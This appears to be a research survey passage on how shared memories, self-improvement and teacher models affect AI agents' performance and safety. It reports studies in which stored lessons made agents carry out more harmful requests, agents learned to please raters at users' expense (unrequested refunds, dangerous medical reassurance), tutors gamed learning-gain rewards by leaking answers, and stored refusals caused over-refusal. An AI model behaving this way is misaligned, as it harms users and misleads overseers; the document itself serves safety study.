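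The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, and the last column gives the range of gains from sharing across four models. Mind2Web did not involve preferences. VitaBench 2.0 tests personal services such as deliveries and travel, and MemoryCode tests whether an agent follows a user's coding rules across sessions.

| Benchmark | No memory | Own preferences | Own preferences and lessons | With shared lessons | Gain from sharing |
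|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, correct steps (%) | 36.90 | – | 43.06 | 47.16 | 2.35 to 4.10 |
| VitaBench 2.0, tasks completed (%) | 6.96 | 26.93 | 26.93 | 29.10 | 1.25 to 2.46 |
| MemoryCode, score out of 100 | 2.58 | 59.84 | 66.41 | 69.32 | 0.16 to 2.91 |

Sharing lessons helped on average with every model, but knowing the user's preferences mattered far more. The Mind2Web test also favoured sharing, because no user had lessons from the websites in their own test tasks. The gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30 when the researchers gave users lessons from about half of those sites, and disappeared when users already had lessons from nearly all of them.

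Agents given access to other people's preferences usually performed worse than agents using ShareMem. On MemoryCode, Gemma 4 scored 50.05 with this access and 56.24 with only local memory. The software labelled each preference with its owner and instructed agents not to apply other people's, but some still did.

Larger shared pools did not help either. ShareMem edits and merges lessons before and after sharing them. On three sets of coding conversations, its pools held 40, 17 and 1 lessons. A version that only added lessons collected 462 to 493 but scored 1.2 to 6.6 points lower on each set. Near-duplicate lessons may have filled the five places available in the prompt. The add-only version also wrote its lessons without seeing the existing ones, so pool size may not be the only cause.

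Poor lessons can do more damage once agents share them. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable runs, ShareMem's score on Mind2Web fell by 5.90 points, compared with 1.53 for local memory. This was partly because the shared lessons usually concerned the same website and so influenced the task more. Neither ShareMem nor XferAgent was tested for safety.

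### How lessons mislead an agent

An average score can hide the tasks that a memory spoils. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measure two rates. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. If b is the share it solved without memory, then

accuracy with memory = b × (1 − Regression) + (1 − b) × Gain

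If an agent's accuracy without the memory (b) is 80%, a Gain of 50% means the memory fixes half of its failures, and a Regression of 10% means it now fails a tenth of the tasks it used to get right. Accuracy then rises by only two points, to 82%.

The researchers examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. An automatic judge traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed:

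- In 70 cases, the lesson was wrong.
- In 41 cases, the lesson was sound but didn't apply to the situation.
- In 45 cases, the agent misused a sound lesson.
- In 28 cases, the memory contained a better lesson that the agent missed.

The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 cases. Agents behave differently from run to run, so some would have failed anyway.

Wrong lessons arise because the verdict of success or failure covers the whole trajectory, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess which action caused the result. In one case, an agent failed at a crafting task in a simulated game, and the model wrote a lesson blaming a procedure that works. A later agent read the warning, avoided the procedure and failed too.

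WikiTrace, built by Lee and colleagues, links each lesson to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed and to the full trajectory. It prompts the agent to open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails. In the crafting example, the agent found a successful run that used the supposedly bad procedure, corrected the lesson and completed the task.

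Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 81.7 with ReasoningBank, 87.0 with WikiTrace's lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from the lessons, with the links adding 3.2 points. Regression was 9.7% when the agent was simply run again without memory, 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links as well. The links raised the cost per task by 17%. These tests measured only task performance.

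In the two environments where lessons from failures and successes were tested separately, those from failures produced higher scores, and using both worked best. But lessons from failures alone also caused the highest Regression, 9.3% on the crafting tasks without links. Adding the links reduced this to 7.1%.

WikiTrace puts every lesson in the prompt, up to about 160 of them, whereas ReasoningBank did worse with lessons from two tasks than with lessons from one. WikiTrace's newer model may cope better with long prompts, and each of its lessons states when it applies. Once the memory outgrows the prompt, the software will have to choose which lessons to fetch, and the agent won't be able to check the ones it doesn't receive.

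## How stored experience changes safety

The memory studies described so far measured only task performance, but Zhao and colleagues also looked at safety. They gave agents lessons only from harmless tasks, then sent the agents harmful requests. The agents carried out more of these requests than they had without the lessons, although the models' weights hadn't changed.

### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

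The researchers used two memory systems from the previous section. Agent Workflow Memory supplied a fixed memory, built from 812 web tasks for the web tests and 269 household tasks for the household tests. ReasoningBank's memory grew as the agent worked. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after each model received the fixed memory.

| Model | BrowserART (100 requests) | Agent-SafetyBench (657 web cases) | SafeAgentBench (269 household tasks) |
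|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

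Claude's rise of six points on BrowserART is only six requests and could easily be luck. Its rise on the household tasks is about 24 tasks, which is less likely to be luck. On Agent-SafetyBench, four of the seven rises are under three points, which errors by the automatic judge could explain. The strongest evidence is that the rate rose in all 21 comparisons. These comparisons aren't fully independent, though, because the models faced the same test requests, and all seven models date from 2024 or 2025.

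As the memory grew, the attack success rate rose during the first tasks and then stayed high. On BrowserART, it reached 51% for GPT-4o and 22% for Claude. The rate did not return to its original level for any model.

A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also tested agents without the lessons, padding their standing instructions to the same length. With padding, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, close to the original 37%, and Claude's stayed at 17%. Across five models and two benchmarks, the lessons raised the rate by between 2.6 and 16 points, while the padding changed it by between −3.3 and +3. Length therefore doesn't explain the result. But the padding only repeated the instructions in more words, so the test can't separate the effect of the lessons' advice from the effect of telling an agent that it has succeeded before.

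### Why the lessons raise risk

Lessons from completed tasks describe how to proceed, and harmless tasks give an agent no reason to learn when to stop. Three annotators examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without the lessons and unsafely with them. They assigned each case one main cause:

- **A sensitive action.** The lesson recommended something that is usually harmless but dangerous in the new setting. One lesson advised the agent to activate key components such as lights. When a user asked it to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent planned to do exactly that.
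- **A general procedure.** The lesson encouraged the agent to work through the steps of any task. After reading that it could succeed by following a sequence of steps, an agent agreed to open a cabinet and break a window.
- **A repaired format.** The lesson helped the agent to write its plan in a form that the software could run.

The first two causes explained most cases on both benchmarks. Repaired formats explained at most 17% of cases on BrowserART, but between 18% and 39% on the household tasks, with the highest share for Claude. In those cases the agent had looked safe earlier because its plans didn't run, and it probably hadn't become more willing to do harm.

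The annotators' percentages on BrowserART are consistent with 20 requests changing from safe to unsafe for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude. The number of requests handled unsafely rose by only 14 for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude with the growing memory, so about six must have changed from unsafe to safe for each model. Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's split of 20 to 6, but it could well explain Claude's split of 11 to 6.

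Zhao and colleagues also varied how many lessons the software fetched. With GPT-4o on Agent-SafetyBench, fetching more lessons led to more unsafe behaviour throughout the run. With Qwen3-14B on the household tasks, agents given seven or nine lessons did worse than those given one or three. Ouyang and colleagues found that fetching more lessons can also lower task success, so fetching fewer may be better for both safety and performance.

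In another test, the researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output at each layer of Qwen3-32B. The lessons remained influential through the deeper layers, while the padding's influence faded. This suggests that the model was using the lessons, but a measure of influence can't show whether a lesson pushed the model towards harm.

### Storing refusals as well

Deployed agents also receive harmful requests, and a growing memory will store how they responded. To simulate this, Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlled which lessons entered the memory. One version stored only the agent's refusals of the harmful tasks, another stored only its successful completions, and a third stored both. They left these 50 tasks out of the later safety tests.

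Lessons from completed harmful tasks made the agents less safe as the run went on. Stored refusals largely prevented this, even when the memory also contained completions, but they also led to the apparent over-refusal described earlier. In the household tests, storing both led to fewer unsafe actions than storing only completions, and more useful work than storing only refusals.

An agent might avoid this trade-off if its lessons explained what made a request dangerous. The lesson "I refused to delete the folder" could discourage all deletion, while "ask before deleting files that have no backup" would still allow routine cleanup. RedDebate, a method in which agents store safety lessons from debates, shows that memory can make agents safer when the lessons are about safety.

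### Learning to please

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise while an agent is improving itself. They tested four routes:

- **The model.** Models that trained on tasks they had written themselves became less safe, and regular checks over 200 training steps showed a gradual decline. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause a similar loss.
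- **The memory.** A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised its strategies over three rounds of repairing software. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%.
- **The tools.** Agents wrote a tool for a harmless job, then received a similar job with a hidden danger. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of runs on the second job were unsafe.
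- **The workflow.** Software rearranged the steps of a coding agent to improve its scores. Attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new arrangement produced three answers and picked one, which favoured detailed malicious code over a harmless imitation.

In the memory test, a quarter of the requests made after learning ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The 20.6% attack success rate may therefore understate the agent's tendency to comply after learning.

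Memory also led agents to repeat whatever had earned good ratings, even when this harmed the user or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one, a service agent whose refunds had pleased customers offered a refund that nobody had requested. In another, a medical agent whose reassurance had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

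With these histories in the prompt, agents behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without them. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the figure measures how agents respond to such a history, not how often one would arise in use.

They also ran a simulation in which a service agent built its own history over 100 conversations. The agent's behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly became much less safe. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This shows that a single event can have a large effect, but a simulation with one agent and ten requests can't show how common such events are.

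A simple fix is to add an instruction that memories are "for reference only" and that the agent must decide for itself. This lowered the coding agent's attack success rate from 20.6% to 13.1% and raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Unsafe behaviour in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. In each test, the instruction recovered less than half of the lost safety.

### The same test on newer models

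In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The two teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication. The table shows rates of unsafe behaviour averaged across the models. The last column shows the results when the researchers added a safety reminder to the prompt.

| Type of agent | No memory (%) | With memory (%) | With memory and reminder (%) |
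|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medical | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Financial | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Each type of agent had about ten cases, so one case changes a model's score by about ten percentage points. Even so, the service result is too large and too consistent to be luck. GPT-5.2 went from no unsafe answers to unsafe answers in every service case, and nine other models gave unsafe answers in 90% or 100% of them. The sales result is less clear, because many models behaved unsafely before they had any memory. In the 2025 test none did, so the test or the judge's standards may have changed.

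Claude Sonnet 4.5 in reasoning mode gave no unsafe answers, with or without memory, so the effect is avoidable. Liu and colleagues don't explain why it didn't occur in this model. An earlier test by Zhao and colleagues found more unsafe behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with memory, especially on household tasks. Apparently, a model can stay safe when given a misleading history of ratings and still become less safe when given lessons about completing tasks.

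The reminder did not work consistently. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in service. Two other models each had two more unsafe cases in sales.

Another experiment in the same report had the opposite result. For 48 hours, the researchers let agents read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the files that described their own behaviour. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Fewer attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B, and one to three fewer attacks succeeded against each of the others. Of the 100 most popular posts on the site, 34 discussed safety. The agents may have become more careful because they had been reading about being careful, which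 fits the idea that the subject of the stored material matters more than whether agents store material at all.

### Whether small losses add up

Some researchers fear that a self-improving agent will lose a little safety with each update until little remains. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, list "generational accumulation" among seven effects that can amplify threats to such agents. Suppose that an agent loses 1% of its safety per generation, meaning each round of self-improvement. After 50 generations it would have lost about 40%. The calculation is

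S₅₀ = S₀ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 × S₀

where S₀ is the initial level of safety. This is arithmetic and not a measurement, since the 1% is an assumption. The answer depends heavily on that number. A loss of 0.1% per generation would total about 5% after 50 generations, and a loss of 5% would total about 92%. The formula also assumes that every generation loses the same proportion and that nothing is ever recovered.

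The available measurements show several patterns. The gradual decline in self-trained models comes closest to the formula. Zhao and colleagues mostly saw an early jump followed by a plateau as agents' memories grew. In their longest run, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 tasks. Its share of safe outcomes fell from about 48% to 45%, a total relative loss of roughly 6%. If every task had removed 1% of the agent's remaining safety, almost none would have been left. The service agent whose behaviour changed at round 60 fits neither a steady loss nor an early jump.

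Losses can also affect only some agents. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that severe failures were concentrated in a few of the paths self-improving agents took, so average performance could rise while individual agents got much worse. The study seems to measure lost task ability rather than dangerous acts, but an average safety score could hide the same problem.

*DoppelVet* (2026) followed agents through ten generations and reports that, with no monitoring, 30.39% of starting agents became less safe at some point. When a simple checker judged each new version on its own, 10.78% did, but only 4.74% were still less safe at the end. More than half of the affected agents recovered, which the compounding formula doesn't allow for. The method tested in the paper cut the share that ever became less safe to 0.43% and still accepted 89.58% of the safe improvements available. But its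 ability to recognise harmful updates varied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.970 on one set of tests and 0.694 on another involving retail tasks.

### Guardrails that learn from their mistakes

Another approach is to leave the agent unchanged and have the guardrail that checks its actions learn instead. A fixed guardrail can't cover every local rule. In a hospital, for instance, a nurse may be allowed to share a patient's details with one colleague but not another. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets a guardrail build a memory from the mistakes that users report.

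A larger model turns each reported mistake into a general rule, such as one permitting people in confidential jobs to share public information. If similar cases have received different verdicts, the system also writes narrower rules for them. It then counts how often each general rule has proved right (s) and wrong (c), and calculates a cautious estimate of its reliability:

confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

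The Beta distribution describes which levels of reliability are plausible given the counts, and δ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. With δ at 10%, a rule with one correct use and no errors gets a confidence of 0.32, while a rule with ten correct uses and no errors gets 0.81. A simple success rate would give both a perfect score. A general rule reaches the guardrail only when its confidence passes a threshold, and developers can set separate thresholds for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them.

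Kim and colleagues tested the system on two sets of privacy questions and one set of harmful agent tasks. The table gives the average F1 score, which is 1 for a guardrail that makes no errors and lower for one that allows or refuses the wrong things.

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
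| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When reports were accurate, ReasoningBank scored almost as well as LiSA, so most of LiSA's gain came from having general rules at all. LiSA's lead grew when some reports were wrong, because a mistaken report can become a rule that affects many later decisions. Under those conditions, removing the confidence threshold lowered LiSA's score from 0.917 to 0.854. With accurate reports, removing it hardly changed the average score, and the narrower rules mattered more than the threshold.

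LiSA adds little delay. It updates its memory between periods of use, so users don't wait for it, and a small guardrail with LiSA gave better results for its response time than larger ones without it. But the simulation reported every mistake at the end of each day, whereas real users would miss many, especially when the guardrail wrongly allows something they never see. The test also scored only the guardrail's verdicts on prepared cases, not what happened after an agent acted on those verdicts.

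*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that learns as agents work. After each task, the system updates the safety instructions, stored lessons, procedures and permissions around the agent. Less often, it retrains a small guard model that judges whether actions are safe. The training penalises the guard more for missing a danger than for blocking a safe action. The model that does the tasks never changes.

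The agents worked through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order and received feedback from the benchmark after each one. SHE, the strongest rival method, also updated its safety instructions as it went.

| System | Unsafe outcomes (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74.71 | 22.66 | 19.24 |
| Agent with a fixed guard | 28.13 | 26.76 | 24.61 |
| SHE | 24.06 | 63.93 | 54.35 |
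| SafeCoEvo, no learning | 28.42 | 43.75 | 39.55 |
| SafeCoEvo, written updates only | 17.97 | 75.20 | 67.19 |
| SafeCoEvo | 14.01 | 76.08 | 70.02 |

The written updates reduced unsafe outcomes by over ten points and raised task completion by more than thirty. This is nearly the reverse of the trade-off that Zhao and colleagues found with stored refusals. One likely reason is that the feedback after each task covered both safety and success, so the lessons could describe how to do the job safely. Many test tasks also involved attacks that interfere with the agent's work, so blocking an attack could help the agent finish.

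The table understates the benefit of retraining the guard, because Cheng and colleagues began retraining it only after the first 512 tasks. The figures imply that retraining cut unsafe outcomes in the second half from about 17% to 9%. Retraining requires computing time and labelled examples of safe and unsafe actions. The benchmark supplied accurate labels, but a company would have to get them from users or reviewers. The tasks also came from recurring scenarios, which gave the system a better chance of reusing what it had learned.

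### Why unsafe versions survive

Even when a system detects a failure, it may keep using the version that failed. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with language models that repeatedly edited small programs for agents. The programs controlled access to protected actions, so the researchers could record exactly when a protected action happened without permission.

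Suppose a program checks a user's permission before every action. To save time, a model edits it to remember the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. The new version passes every test. Later, the service starts letting managers delegate their access to assistants. When a manager loses access, the assistant should lose it too, but the assistant's token stays the same, so the edited program keeps acting on the old answer. The original program would still work correctly because it checks permission every time.

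After a change of this kind, 22 of 24 program versions edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, although all had passed the earlier tests. Ordinary editing soon repaired them, but the problem lasted in systems that keep an archive of programs and choose between them by their recorded scores. Using parts of two existing self-improvement systems, Zhang and colleagues found that old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 of 48 runs, even though every affected archive contained a correct alternative.

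Running the new tests on the archived programs and updating their scores removed all 22 failures. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, three of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores. Retesting helped only with dangers that the tests covered.

Which program the system retested also mattered. In a related experiment with 72 runs, retesting only the program that the model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs in use, while retesting the program that would run left none on the main tests.

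Failures can also persist when the system finds nothing better. Many systems follow a rule like this:

next version = the best candidate that passes, or the current version if none passes

When every proposed repair fails, the rule keeps the current version running, even if that version has failed too. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs and had two models propose repairs. All the proposed repairs failed for six programs with GPT-5.6 Sol and for eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current version left all of those programs unsafe. Returning to the original program restored safety every time, but this was nearly guaranteed because the original was known to be correct. The more informative result is how often even capable models failed to repair a program at the first attempt.

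The original program is a safe fallback only while it passes the current tests. In another experiment, a change in the rules made every earlier program invalid, and the system had to pause until a model wrote one that worked.

The original version can also be a better starting point for repairs. Three weaker models tried to repair the 42 failed programs over six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed version, compared with one when they had edited the original. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder, so the benefit may be smaller with better editors.

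Programs could still improve with these safeguards in place. In a longer study, systems that tested every new version, or returned to an earlier version that passed, ended with fully correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. That saving excludes the cost of testing, which could be greater than the saving if a program runs only a few times.

A memory of written lessons could fail in the same way. XferAgent, for example, ranks lessons by their past success, so a lesson that worked under old rules might keep a high score until enough agents had failed with it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Lessons are also harder to check than permission rules. A test can establish whether a program acted without authority, but whether "delete the largest folder first" is sound or disastrous advice depends on the laptop.

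Stricter checks also reject useful updates. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that agents adopted from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements that agents missed rose from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. A missed improvement can also be a safety problem when the rules have changed, because the agent may keep following an outdated rule.

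## Teaching by explanation

A teacher model can choose its explanations according to what one particular student, usually a smaller model, gets wrong. A lesson in external memory, by contrast, is the same for every agent that retrieves it. The student usually reads the teacher's explanations in its prompt, but developers can also train it on them.

### Choosing what to explain

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) studied teachers that could explain only a limited share of the questions. Most of its tests used yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts. The teacher's explanation gave facts but not the answer.

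For each question, the teacher predicts how likely the student is to answer correctly with and without an explanation. It makes these predictions by reading a few examples of the student's past answers and imitating the student. The predicted gain is

U = p(right with explanation) − p(right without explanation)

and the teacher explains the questions with the largest U. Suppose that it has three questions and can explain only one:

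| Question | Without explanation | With explanation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With no help, the student should get 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3 questions right on average. Explaining B raises this to 1.8. Explaining C, the question the student finds hardest, raises it only to 1.4, because the student would probably still get C wrong.

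The student in the main test was a small Flan-T5 model from 2022, which answered 58.5% of the questions correctly on its own. Accuracy rose to 60.4% when a larger Flan-T5 model explained a random fifth of the questions, and to 67.8% when this teacher chose which fifth to explain. It peaked at 71.3% with two-fifths explained, then fell to 63.0% when the teacher explained everything, because some of its explanations lowered the student's accuracy.

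These results overstate the method's benefit, because the teacher knew the correct answers and could withhold explanations that would have misled the student. When the teacher had to rely on its own answers to choose a fifth of the questions to explain, the student's accuracy was only 62.3%. The drop was smaller with a stronger teacher. Under the same conditions, LLaMA-65B raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 61.1% to 66.2%, compared with 62.3% when it chose questions at random.

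The teacher can also adapt an explanation to the student. Saha and colleagues did this by showing the teacher human explanations that had corrected the student's earlier mistakes. One question asked whether the US president during the Spanish-American War died in a similar way to Abraham Lincoln. The student answered wrongly after a general explanation that covered both wars and both presidents in five sentences. It answered correctly after a personal explanation that stated only that William McKinley was assassinated in 1901 and was the 25th president. Over all the questions, with a fifth of them explained, personal explanations raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

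The student also improved on later questions that came without explanations. The researchers added explained examples to its prompt, two at a time, and tested it on new questions. Its accuracy rose from 55.7% with two examples to 61.6% with ten. It reached 57.9% with ten examples that gave answers but no explanations, and 53.9% with ten whose explanations it had written itself.

Newer models may be able to work out what a student knows without seeing its past answers. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a game in which a learner moves down a network and collects points, but knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the learner's path and reveals one link. Most models' choices best fitted a strategy of inferring which links the learner did not know and revealing the one with the largest expected gain. Before teaching, some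 models may mark useful gaps without using them well. The researchers asked the models to mark three links the learner might not know before choosing one to reveal, an exercise that had improved people's teaching in an earlier experiment. The models marked sensible links, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

### Rewarding explanations that a student can follow

In those experiments, nobody trained the teachers to teach. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did so with reinforcement learning. A model that must solve hard problems to earn a reward learns nothing from the problems it never solves. They therefore give the teacher both the question and the solution, and the teacher only has to write an explanation that connects them. Leaving out some details, the reward is

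reward = average ln π_S(solution | question, explanation) − λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

where π_S is the student and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is high when the student, after reading the explanation, finds the known solution likely. The second term compares the two models' probabilities for each token of the explanation. The teacher's prompt contains the solution, while the student's contains only the question and the explanation so far. The divergence is therefore large wherever the explanation makes a leap that the student would not have expected.

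Without the second term, the teacher could get a high reward by repeating the solution. Suppose that the student gives each token of the solution a probability of 0.9 after reading a repetition and 0.6 after reading a step-by-step explanation. The logarithms are −0.11 and −0.51, so the repetition scores higher. But a student that hasn't seen the solution wouldn't expect it to appear without any steps leading to it, so the divergence is larger for the repetition. If it is 2 for the repetition and 0.4 for the explanation, and λ is 0.5, the rewards become −1.11 and −0.71, and the teacher learns to give the steps. The full reward also counts the worst single token in each term, so one step that the student couldn't follow lowers the reward even if the rest of a long explanation is easy.

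Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters and then trained students on its explanations. A student of the same size averaged 49.5% across two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, compared with 46.6% for a student trained on edited solutions from much larger reasoning models. With only 1,000 training examples, the scores were 47.4% and 42.4%. Some of these differences come from very few questions. With the full training set, the student trained on explanations led by only one problem on the AIME competition. These tests also don't measure whether the students picked up other traits along with the reasoning, which is a known risk of copying a teacher's outputs.

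### Rewarding the learning gain

A more direct reward is the learning gain, the student's success without help after the lesson minus its success before:

gain = p(after) − p(before)

This resembles training advisers on task outcomes, except that an adviser helps during the task, whereas a teacher has to finish before the test begins.

The easiest way for a teacher to raise the gain is to tell the student the answer. Suppose a student solves a problem 40% of the time, and a good lesson would raise this to 70%, a gain of 0.3. If the test repeats the same problem with the lesson still in the student's prompt, a teacher that states the answer can raise success to almost 100%, a gain of nearly 0.6. The student has only copied the answer and may do no better on the next problem. TutorRL, a 2025 method, tests the student this way but subtracts a penalty for giving the answer away. *The Assistance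 Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) found that TutorRL's tutor still gave away the solution in 83% of conversations.

Two methods from October 2026 deal with the problem differently. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the student on the same problem but keeps the answer out of its prompt. Another model checks every message from the teacher, and the software blocks any that reveal the final answer and returns a fixed reply such as "Don't directly show me the answer." Blocked messages never reach the student, so they can't raise the gain. The teacher may still demonstrate steps and intermediate results.

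Sherpa also trains the teacher to adapt to the student. Each student has a hidden preference, such as comparing two approaches or seeing one step at a time, and the software blocks messages that don't match it. The researchers tried simply prompting the student models to have preferences, but those students improved about equally whatever the teaching style.

The students were copies of Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 36% of the test problems without a teacher. They solved 48.6% after lessons from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 69.0% after lessons from the trained one. With three student preferences that were absent from the teacher's training, success rose from 47.9% to 65.1%. Some of this improvement probably comes from the teacher learning to get its messages past the checks. But students with no preference also did better with a teacher trained on varied students (76.2%) than with one trained only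 on students with no preference (63.1%).

After the lesson, the students are still tested on the problem the teacher has just worked through, so these figures don't measure how much of the lesson they could apply to other problems. Xu and colleagues found that the training improved replies outside their own set-up. When 96 high-school teachers compared pairs of replies to pupils' questions, they preferred the trained model's reply in 79.6% of the judgements that weren't ties. However, the model became worse at locating pupils' mistakes, and its score on a standard test fell from 37.1% to 30.3%.

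EDUARDO, the method of Macina and colleagues, changes the test. The student has to solve a new version of the problem with different numbers or a different story. Before the test, the software replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)", so the student keeps only what it wrote itself. The student attempts the new problem 16 times with these notes, and the system compares the result with 16 attempts made before any lesson. The reward for a positive gain is

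gain = [p(after) − p(before)] / [1 − p(before)]

before a reduction for long-winded tutoring. Improving from 40% to 70% and from 80% to 90% both earn 0.5, because each removes half of the remaining failures.

The tutor can still be rewarded for giving the solution away, because the student can copy it into its own notes. EDUARDO therefore uses another model to check the whole conversation. If the tutor stated something false or gave the solution away, it receives a fixed penalty instead of the gain. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with the full method and with one part removed at a time. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's in recorded lessons.

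| Training | Learning gain | Solution given away (%) | Preferred to human teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 | 78 |
| No penalty for errors or giving the solution away | 0.23 | 61 | 65 |
| Tutor's messages left visible | 0.24 | 13 | 65 |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47 | 56 |

The 13% is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's conversations hit a length limit. The learning gain was nearly the same for all four tutors, even though one gave away the solution about twice as often as the tutor with the full training. Changing the test was therefore not enough to stop the tutor from giving away solutions, and most of the reduction came from the penalty. The other two parts of the training improved the replies in the recorded lessons. Macina and colleagues ran each version only once, at one model size, so small differences are weak evidence.

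The tutors still gave away some solutions despite the penalty. The 27-billion-parameter version did so in 9% of conversations, the same as before training, compared with 5% to 7% for the two Gemini models in the same test.

Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about penalties. When they penalised the teacher for each blocked message, its average score for teaching replies fell from 79.2% to 70.6%, and to 66.0% with a larger penalty. But Sherpa blocks the message before it reaches the student, so the teacher gets no reward for telling even without a penalty. The penalties also covered messages whose only fault was not suiting the student's preference. In EDUARDO the message reaches the student, and a tutor that isn't penalised for telling has no reason to stop.

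The reward also affects which teaching moves a tutor drops. After training, the largest EDUARDO model asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, and gave answers in 2.2%, down from 15.5%. It stopped setting independent work entirely. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so work that would help only with later problems never earned a reward.

### Training the student to use a teacher

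An explanation only helps a student that can use it. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) keep the teacher fixed and train the student. Social meta-learning is a term from psychology for learning how to learn from other people. The student attempts a mathematics problem, and a teacher that can see the correct answer comments on the attempt without solving the problem. They continue for up to four turns, and the student earns a reward if it reaches the right answer. The reward is smaller if the student takes longer.

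The teacher can be a copy of the same model, because its advantage comes from seeing the answer. Training with a stronger teacher made little difference, although a stronger teacher helped during use. Students trained on four-turn conversations kept improving for up to ten turns when tested. Practice on mathematics also helped them use feedback on programming problems, and vice versa.

The researchers also tested the students on a task they had not seen in training, where a user reveals a mathematics problem piece by piece. Gemma-3-12B solved 62.7% of these problems before training, 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, and 69.9% after social meta-learning. All three versions solved between 92% and 95% when they received the whole problem at once, so the improvement came mainly from handling the conversation better.

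Reinforcement learning alone was slow to teach the students to ask questions, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage of training on example conversations. In these, the software sometimes replaced the student's wrong answer with a useful question that the same model had written with access to the correct answer. After both stages, the student was over five times as likely to ask for clarification when the problem was incomplete, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

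The agent in the laptop example also needed to ask a question before acting. But a student that asks for a missing number may not ask about a missing backup, because the user's request to free disk space looks complete. The researchers measured only the student's success at mathematics and programming and how often it asked questions.

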